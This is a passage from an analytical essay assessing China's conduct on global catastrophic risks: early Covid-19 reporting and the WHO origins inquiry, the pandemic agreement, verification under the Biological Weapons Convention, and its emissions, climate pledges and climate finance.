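The first report was therefore fairly prompt, and the more damaging delays came afterwards. Infections were doubling about once a week, so they probably more than doubled between 2 and 11 January, while laboratories elsewhere had no genome from which to design a test. In a 2020 study in *Nature*, Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated that China would have had 66% fewer cases by late February if it had introduced its controls one week earlier, and 95% fewer with controls three weeks earlier.

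The online reporting system did not prevent this, because the obstacle was political. On 27 January Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, said on state television that a local government could release such information only with authorisation. Software can send a report to Beijing in seconds, but someone must dare to file it and officials in Beijing must agree to publish it.

Other governments also wasted time. An independent panel that reviewed the response for WHO in 2021 called February 2020 a lost month because most countries waited to see what would happen, even though they had the virus's genome and had seen Wuhan locked down. Earlier openness from China might therefore have made less difference than Lai's figures suggest, at least outside China.

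### What the WHO's advisers asked for

In 2021, WHO appointed a group of 27 scientists to advise it on where new diseases come from. In its *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2*, which WHO published in June 2025, the group concluded that the available evidence best supports a natural origin for the virus that causes Covid-19, in which it passed to people from bats, directly or through another animal. But the group could not say when, where or how this happened. The closest known bat viruses are too different to be the direct source. The Huanan market in Wuhan, which sold live wild animals, played a significant part in the early spread, but about 45% of the earliest known patients had no recorded contact with any market.

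The advisers found no scientific evidence that favoured deliberate manipulation of the virus over natural change. They could not rule out a laboratory accident, or show that one had happened, because they lacked most of the information they needed. WHO had asked China for:

- hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients;
- more detail about the animals sold at markets in Wuhan;
- health records of laboratory staff, and documents on research and safety at the Wuhan Institute of Virology and other laboratories in the city.

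When the assessment came out, WHO said that China had shared none of this. The advisers had also asked Germany and the United States for information, including the data behind government reports, and had not received everything they needed. WHO's director-general said that neither his staff nor the advisers had seen other governments' intelligence reports on the subject, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*. The Chinese, Russian and Cambodian members of the group asked for their names to be left off the assessment.

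China had given its answer two months earlier in a white paper, the State Council Information Office's *Covid-19 Prevention, Control and Origins Tracing* (2025), issued on 30 April. Twelve days before that, the White House had launched a website blaming Covid-19 on a leak from a Chinese laboratory, as Free Malaysia Today's *Beijing says Covid-19 originated in US in response to Trump's claim* (2025) reports. The white paper states that China shared information "without reservation" and fully met its duties under the Health Regulations. Its chronology says China identified the virus on 8 January and sent WHO the genome on 12 January, but omits Zhang's release on the 11th.

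Chinese officials' account of the virus's origin relies heavily on a joint study with WHO in early 2021, in which 17 Chinese and 17 foreign experts rated a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". The officials say that nothing has contradicted the study since and that the work in China "has ended". They say Covid-19 may have appeared first in the United States and that investigators should turn there.

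Some of the Chinese evidence is good. Researchers tested 43,850 blood samples that people in Wuhan had donated between September and December 2019 and found no antibodies to the virus. That makes a large, unnoticed epidemic in the city during the autumn unlikely, but it does little to explain how the first people caught the virus in late November or December. Officials also cite 457 samples from animals at the Huanan market, all of which tested negative, but investigators did not sample the live wild mammals of most interest, such as raccoon dogs, which were gone by the time they arrived. In 2023 foreign scientists found raccoon dog DNA in virus-positive swabs from the market. China's disease centre had collected the swabs in early 2020 but had only just put the data online.

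The argument for a foreign origin is weaker. In September 2020 Chinese scientists isolated live virus from imported frozen food packaging in Qingdao, so frozen goods may be able to carry it. But Covid-19 had already spread worldwide by then. Frozen food could have started the Wuhan outbreak only if the virus was circulating abroad first, and Saudi Gazette reported that WHO's advisers found no sign of that before December 2019.

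China's refusal to hand over the health records of laboratory staff does not make a laboratory accident more likely than a natural origin. A government hiding an accident would refuse, but so might one that was embarrassed that wild animals were still sold in crowded markets years after SARS, or one that didn't want foreigners auditing its laboratories. Because the refusal fits all of these explanations, it is poor evidence for any of them. It is much better evidence of how much information other countries can expect from China in the next outbreak, whatever the cause.

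### What China has supplied

Chinese officials can point to large amounts of aid and exports. According to the white paper, China supplied other countries with 430 billion masks and 18 billion testing kits between January 2020 and May 2022. It also gave WHO US$50 million early in the pandemic and sent 38 teams of medical experts to 34 countries in 2020. The totals for masks and kits evidently include goods that other countries bought, and China sold most of the vaccines it sent abroad. Still, Chinese vaccines, whether sold or donated, protected people in many poorer countries at a time when rich Western countries were keeping most of their own.

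China also supported the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025. The United States had already announced that it would leave WHO and took no part in the vote. Under the agreement's most important provision, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating drug companies would aim to give WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, tests and treatments they make during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation.

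Governments left the details to an annex, which they have not finished. They missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and states can't sign the WHO pandemic agreement until the annex is complete, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text. Three more rounds are due by March, and governments aim to finish by May 2027, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026).

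The main dispute is over whether sharing guarantees anything in return. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that rich countries want researchers to be able to use genetic sequences anonymously. Developing countries object that nobody could then tell which company had used a sequence and owed them vaccines. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that in September governments were still discussing what a country must do when it detects a pathogen and how to define a "pathogen with pandemic potential". That definition could matter a great deal in the first days of an outbreak, when doctors may know only that their patients have an unusual pneumonia.

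A finished annex would give poorer countries a better reason to share, but it probably wouldn't have changed much in Wuhan. China has large vaccine makers of its own, and nothing suggests that its officials delayed releasing the genome because they feared missing out on foreign vaccines. They seem to have been more worried about public alarm and about who had permission to speak.

China has also offered more money to WHO, which lost its largest donor when the American withdrawal took effect in January 2026. The United States had contributed about $1.3 billion for 2022 and 2023. In May 2025 China pledged $500 million over five years, which may include membership dues it would owe anyway. At $100 million a year, the pledge would replace less than a sixth of what the United States used to give, but it is still a clear case of China funding a public good that the United States has stopped funding.

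The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines may be the best example of joint responsibility in this field. Scientists at Tianjin University wrote them with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States and a worldwide network of science academies. They were published in 2021, when American and Chinese politicians were accusing each other over Covid-19. The guidelines contain ten principles for codes of conduct. For example, scientists should weigh the risks of an experiment before starting it and consider how others might misuse the results, and universities and laboratories should train their staff and supervise risky work. Adopting the principles makes an accident less likely, but they are voluntary and do not require anyone to tell another country when one happens.

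The masks, the vaccines, the money for WHO and the guidelines support the official picture of China as a supplier of public goods, while SARS, the events of January 2020 and the missing Wuhan data support the critics. The laboratory escape of 2004 and the bird flu of 2013 show that Chinese officials can disclose bad news quickly, but the New York Times reported in 2018 that China had withheld H7N9 bird flu samples from American laboratories for more than a year. For a catastrophic pandemic, the critics' evidence should count for more, because other countries can make their own masks but can't replace a warning from the place where the outbreak starts.

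### Biological weapons

A biological weapon could also start a pandemic. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from developing, making or stockpiling such weapons, but gives nobody the job of checking compliance. The Soviet Union would not accept inspections, and Western governments, which thought germs had little military value, settled for a ban without them. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Compliance is also difficult to check because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, and a laboratory can destroy a stock of germs and grow another from a tiny sample. A state that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where China and the other permanent members have a veto.

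In 1995 governments began trying to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, and by 2001 they had a draft protocol of more than 200 pages. Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* that more than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks supported the text as the basis for an agreement. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected it, saying that no changes could make it acceptable, and the talks collapsed. According to the Arms Control Association, American officials argued that the protocol would do little to deter cheating and feared it would expose the secrets of drug companies and biological defence programmes.

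China joined a statement of disappointment by the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, but made no public comment of its own at the time (Rissanen 2001, *Deep Disappointment But Restrained Reactions to US Decision*). Some specialists think the talks would have failed even without the American decision, because other states were holding out for concessions that would have weakened the convention.

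Since then China has repeatedly called for new negotiations on a binding protocol with verification, and the United States has been the main obstacle. This reverses the two countries' usual positions on inspections. However, China risked little by making these calls as long as everybody expected the United States to refuse.

In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts this with decades of "tepid and ambiguous" American statements, and notes that Russia quickly called the idea "brilliant". An AI system could compare trade records, scientific papers and the reports that governments already file, and flag inconsistencies, but someone would still have to visit any suspicious laboratory. Georgetown Security Studies Review's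 *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that such a system can't create a verification regime that the convention's members have not agreed to.

China's proposals have mostly concerned access to technology. In 2016 China and Pakistan suggested a mechanism to deal with export controls and international cooperation together, and China later sponsored a UN resolution on the peaceful uses of technology, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Many developing countries think Western export controls keep them from medicine and industry they have a right to. Western governments reply that they can't safely sell equipment for growing pathogens to a buyer whose laboratories nobody inspects. Verification would make both problems easier to solve.

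In November 2022, China and Russia cast the only Security Council votes for an inquiry into Russian claims about American-backed biological laboratories in Ukraine, although Russia had produced no convincing evidence for them. China had already refused a second WHO study that would have included an audit of laboratories in Wuhan, so its vote did little to strengthen its credibility as a supporter of inspections. A binding protocol would have to apply to laboratories in both China and the United States.

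Members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group in 2022 to recommend ways to strengthen the treaty, including through verification. In August 2026 the group made progress on a way to review new science, but countries remained deeply divided over export controls, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Only five negotiating days were left before a December deadline, and a full review conference was due to follow in 2027. The group works by consensus, so any member, including China or the United States, can block an inspection system.

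## Climate change and the size of China's share

Governments have argued for more than thirty years about how much each should do about climate change. China emits almost a third of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, but it still claims the lighter duties of a developing country.

### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Under the UN Framework Convention of 1992, states must protect the climate according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Each state's duty depends on how much it has contributed to the problem and what it is able to do about it. The convention divided countries using two lists. The industrialised countries in Annex I, including Russia, had to lead in cutting emissions. Of these, 23 mostly Western countries were also listed in Annex II and had to give poorer countries financial help. China was on neither list.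 The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions limits only for Annex I countries, and the United States never ratified it, partly because China had no limit.

Leaving China off the lists was easy to justify in 1992, when its income per person was about $400 a year. By 2024 it was about $13,700, just below the World Bank's threshold for a high-income country. China became the largest emitter of greenhouse gases in 2006, according to Inside Climate News' *China Could Reach Peak Greenhouse Gas Emissions Sooner Than Beijing Planned*. But the lists have hardly changed, and they also leave out Singapore and Saudi Arabia. Chinese officials can reply that the average American still earns about six times as much as the average Chinese person.

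The Paris Agreement of 2015 largely replaced the 1992 lists for cutting emissions. Each government now sets its own target and renews it every five years. The old principle applies "in the light of different national circumstances", wording that Xi and Barack Obama had used in a joint announcement in 2014. The lists still matter for finance, because developed countries must provide money and the agreement doesn't define "developed".

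### Three ways to count

The Global Carbon Project, an international network of scientists, publishes a yearly account of the world's carbon dioxide called the Global Carbon Budget. The 2026 edition projects emissions of 38.2 billion tonnes from fossil fuels and cement this year. China's share is 32% and the United States' is 13%, according to *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, which works out to about 12.2 billion and 5 billion tonnes. *World's biggest historic polluter* (Evans, 2026) adds up countries' emissions since 1850, including those from cutting down forests. The per-person figures below divide these amounts by today's populations.

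| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fossil carbon dioxide, 2026 | 32% | 13% |
| Fossil carbon dioxide per person, 2026 | About 9 tonnes | About 14 tonnes |
| Share of all carbon dioxide since 1850 | 13% | 20% |
| Carbon dioxide since 1850 per person living today | About 240 tonnes | About 1,550 tonnes |

Current emissions totals show where cuts would do the most good. A 10% cut by China would reduce global emissions about as much as a 25% cut by the United States. By this measure, China has the largest duty of any country to cut emissions.

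Emissions per person matter to anyone who thinks a Chinese family has as much right to heating and transport as an American one. They are a reason for the United States to cut by a larger percentage than China. They no longer give China much of an argument against Europe, because the EU's 6% share comes to only about 5 tonnes per person. Quaschning's *Climate Killer Carbon Dioxide* puts China's energy-related emissions per person close to Japan's and above Germany's, and notes that some of China's come from making goods for export.

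Cumulative emissions show who caused the warming so far, which Kopra, following Miller, calls outcome responsibility. By this measure, the United States clearly bears the most responsibility. Counting only from 1990, when governments knew much more about the danger, would raise China's share. At present rates, China's total since 1850 would pass that of the United States in the mid-2050s.

### The 2035 pledge

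In September 2025 Xi told the United Nations that China would cut its net greenhouse gas emissions by 7 to 10% from their peak by 2035 and would "strive to do better". It was China's first promise of an absolute cut, and it covers every greenhouse gas. The same week, Trump told the General Assembly that climate change was "the greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world". Gittings thinks this contrast makes China's pledges look even more impressive, even if critics are right that they should go further.

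Xi gave no year or tonnage for the peak, so a higher peak would make the promise easier to keep. If emissions in 2025 were close to the peak, the size of the promised cut can be estimated. *Global Greenhouse Gas emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (Gratton, 2026) reports EU data that put China's emissions at about 16 billion tonnes, counting other gases by their warming effect. A cut of 7 to 10% would then be 1.1 to 1.6 billion tonnes a year, roughly a fifth to a quarter of US emissions. Down To Earth's *GHG emissions reached all-time high in 2025* gives figures from Climate TRACE, a group that tracks emissions partly by satellite. They imply a total of about 17.4 billion tonnes and a cut of 1.2 to 1.7 billion.

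Analysts at the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), which tracks China's emissions closely, had called for a cut of at least 30%. Whether 10% is enough depends heavily on how one divides the world's remaining carbon budget, which CSIRO puts at 1,035 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for 2°C of warming. The table divides this budget equally among everyone alive today, first ignoring past emissions and then counting each country's emissions since 1850 against its share. It assumes that China's carbon dioxide emissions fall by 10% by 2035 and then in a straight line to zero.

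| | Past emissions ignored | Past emissions counted |
|---|---|---|
| China's remaining share | 175 billion tonnes | 280 billion tonnes |
| American remaining share | 44 billion tonnes | None, and 390 billion tonnes overdrawn |
| Year by which China must reach zero | About 2048 | About 2067 |

China aims for carbon neutrality before 2060. For the less ambitious of the Paris Agreement's two temperature goals, that is comfortably early if countries' past emissions count against their shares of the carbon budget, and at least a decade too late if they don't. Scientific American's *China’s CO2 Emissions Might Have Finally Peaked* counts past emissions in its remark that Russia, the United States and the EU used up their carbon budgets long ago. For the 1.5°C goal, the remaining budget is only 150 billion tonnes, and China's plans are too slow by either method. Even if past emissions count, China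 would have to reach zero by about 2040.

The pledge is also weak compared with what China is already doing. Xi promised 3,600 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity by 2035, and China had passed 2,000 by October 2026. It could reach the target by adding about 175 gigawatts a year, half of what it added in 2024. Many observers therefore expect China to do better than it promised, as it did when it met its 2030 target for wind and solar six years early.

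China's record on emissions themselves is less reassuring. It planned to cut its carbon intensity, the emissions per unit of economic output, by 18% between 2020 and 2025. It managed only 12%, according to Lauri Myllyvirta, CREA's lead analyst, quoted in Live Science's *China's carbon emissions may have reached a critical turning point*. He told Inside Climate News that emissions were no longer growing as they had up to 2023, but were "also not coming down the way they need to".

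### Whether emissions have peaked

China's carbon dioxide emissions fell by 3.1% in the third quarter of 2026, the largest quarterly drop since the Covid-19 lockdowns of 2022. Myllyvirta (2026) finds in *China’s quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid* that emissions have been flat or falling since March 2024. The Global Carbon Project projects a fall of 0.9% for 2026 as a whole, after two years of slow growth. The datasets differ on whether emissions were already falling in 2025, but they all show China's emissions close to their peak.

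Much of this year's drop came from the war with Iran, which closed the Strait of Hormuz. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports a projected fall of 4.6% in China's emissions from oil, the largest in any major region. Coal emissions will probably rise by 0.3% over the year, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). In the same release, Glen Peters, a climate researcher based in Norway, warns that a one-year drop does not mean emissions have peaked unless structural change caused it.

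Some of the change looks structural. In the third quarter, output from solar, wind and nuclear power grew by more than twice as much as total electricity demand, so coal plants generated 3.3% less. Electric vehicles made up 67% of car sales in September and half of heavy truck sales. Myllyvirta told AFP that he expects oil use to recover somewhat if prices fall, but thinks it had probably peaked before the war (Arab News, *China sees fastest emissions drop since COVID-19 due to Mideast war*, 2026). Other causes could easily reverse. Cement and steel emissions are falling because China is building less, and the government could respond to slower growth with another round of construction.

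A peak in China's carbon dioxide emissions around 2025 now seems more likely than not. But a long plateau at 12 billion tonnes a year would use up the world's remaining carbon budget almost as quickly as slow growth would, so how fast emissions fall after the peak matters more than when the peak occurs.

### New coal plants

China is still building coal plants at close to record rates, although coal's share of its electricity fell from 63% in 2020 to 54% in 2025, according to Climate Action Tracker, a group that assesses national climate policies. China's energy agency says that in the first six months of 2026 the share fell below half for the first time. Coal's share can fall while China builds more plants because the average plant runs for fewer hours.

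Officials defend new coal plants mainly as backup for windless evenings and heatwaves, and power shortages in 2021 gave them good reason to worry. That defence is getting weaker. In 2025 China added 75 gigawatts of energy storage while peak demand rose by 55 gigawatts, according to Carbon Brief's *China's CO2 emissions have now been 'flat or falling' for 21 months*. Once a plant is built, its owner and the local government also want it to run. Building clean power is not enough if the grid can't use it. Emissions rose by 2% early in 2026 because of "wasted" wind and solar power, according to a headline on Carbon Brief's *Emissions* page.

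### Who pays

Climate finance is the area where China is furthest from accepting the duties of a rich country. Before the UN climate conference in Turkey in November 2026, Beijing said it wanted to discuss "old problems", including rich countries' inadequate emissions cuts and lack of financial support, according to dpa-AFX's *Chinas CO2-Ausstoß laut Analyse deutlich gesunken*. The complaint has force because the United States, which has the largest cumulative emissions, has announced that it is leaving the climate convention.

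In 2024 governments agreed on a goal of $300 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2035. Developed countries are to take the lead, and China may contribute voluntarily. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that year that China had provided or mobilised 177 billion yuan since 2016, which is about $24 billion, or roughly $3 billion a year. "Mobilised" can include loans and private investment as well as grants. If every country paid towards the $300 billion according to its emissions since 1850, China would owe about $38 billion a year and the United States about $61 billion. Nobody proposes exactly this, because India and other poor countries would also have to pay. But the calculation shows why China, which likes to cite cumulative emissions when discussing American duties, prefers to base its own on its status as a developing country under the 1992 convention.

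China has probably helped poorer countries more by making solar panels and batteries cheap than by giving them money. However, it mostly sells these products, and they don't meet a country's need for sea walls.

### Duty and industrial interest

Gittings credits China with significant practical progress, such as moving freight from aircraft to trains and running container ships on methanol. The Global Carbon Project's scientists estimate that China accounts for half of the emissions the world avoids through renewable energy and electric vehicles. China has done more that outsiders can measure on climate change than on any other catastrophic risk.

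Chinese officials usually present climate policy as part of development. Even in the 2023 white paper, where the government asked whether civilisation could survive, the climate passages echo Xi's call for "green and low-carbon development", according to Gittings. Official texts contain little about the less likely but far worse possibility that the planet warms much more than expected. Chinese researchers have studied that possibility, including those at Tsinghua who helped write the risk assessment Gittings cites, but it has not visibly shaped the targets. A government trying to avoid catastrophe would base its targets on how much warming it must rule out, rather than on which emissions cuts it can afford while pursuing development.

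The development approach is open to the objection that China acts on climate only when its duty to do so matches its industrial interests. Clean energy accounted for more than a third of China's economic growth in 2025 and over 90% of the increase in investment, according to The Ethicalist's *China's CO₂ Emissions Fall for Second Year*. Electric cars also make China less dependent on imported oil, a benefit that the closure of Hormuz made obvious. These benefits might have led China to do much the same even if its government cared nothing for the climate.

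China's economic self-interest in cutting emissions is partly good news for other countries, because a profitable policy will probably survive a change of leader or a dispute with Washington. But they can't rely on self-interest to produce unprofitable cuts, and China will need many of those to get from a 10% cut to carbon neutrality.

The two motives are easiest to tell apart in the chemicals industry. Making chemicals from coal reduces China's need for imported oil and gas but releases a lot of carbon dioxide, so China has security and commercial reasons to expand the industry and climate reasons to restrain it. Emissions from chemicals grew by 12% in 2025, while those from most other sectors fell. Myllyvirta told Inside Climate News that American tariffs had pushed China to speed up its own production. Growth in coal-based chemicals slowed in 2026, but he attributes that to expensive coal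 and weak demand, not to climate policy. If Beijing capped the industry when coal was cheap and demand was strong, or closed young coal plants that were still profitable, it would be accepting a loss for the sake of the climate.
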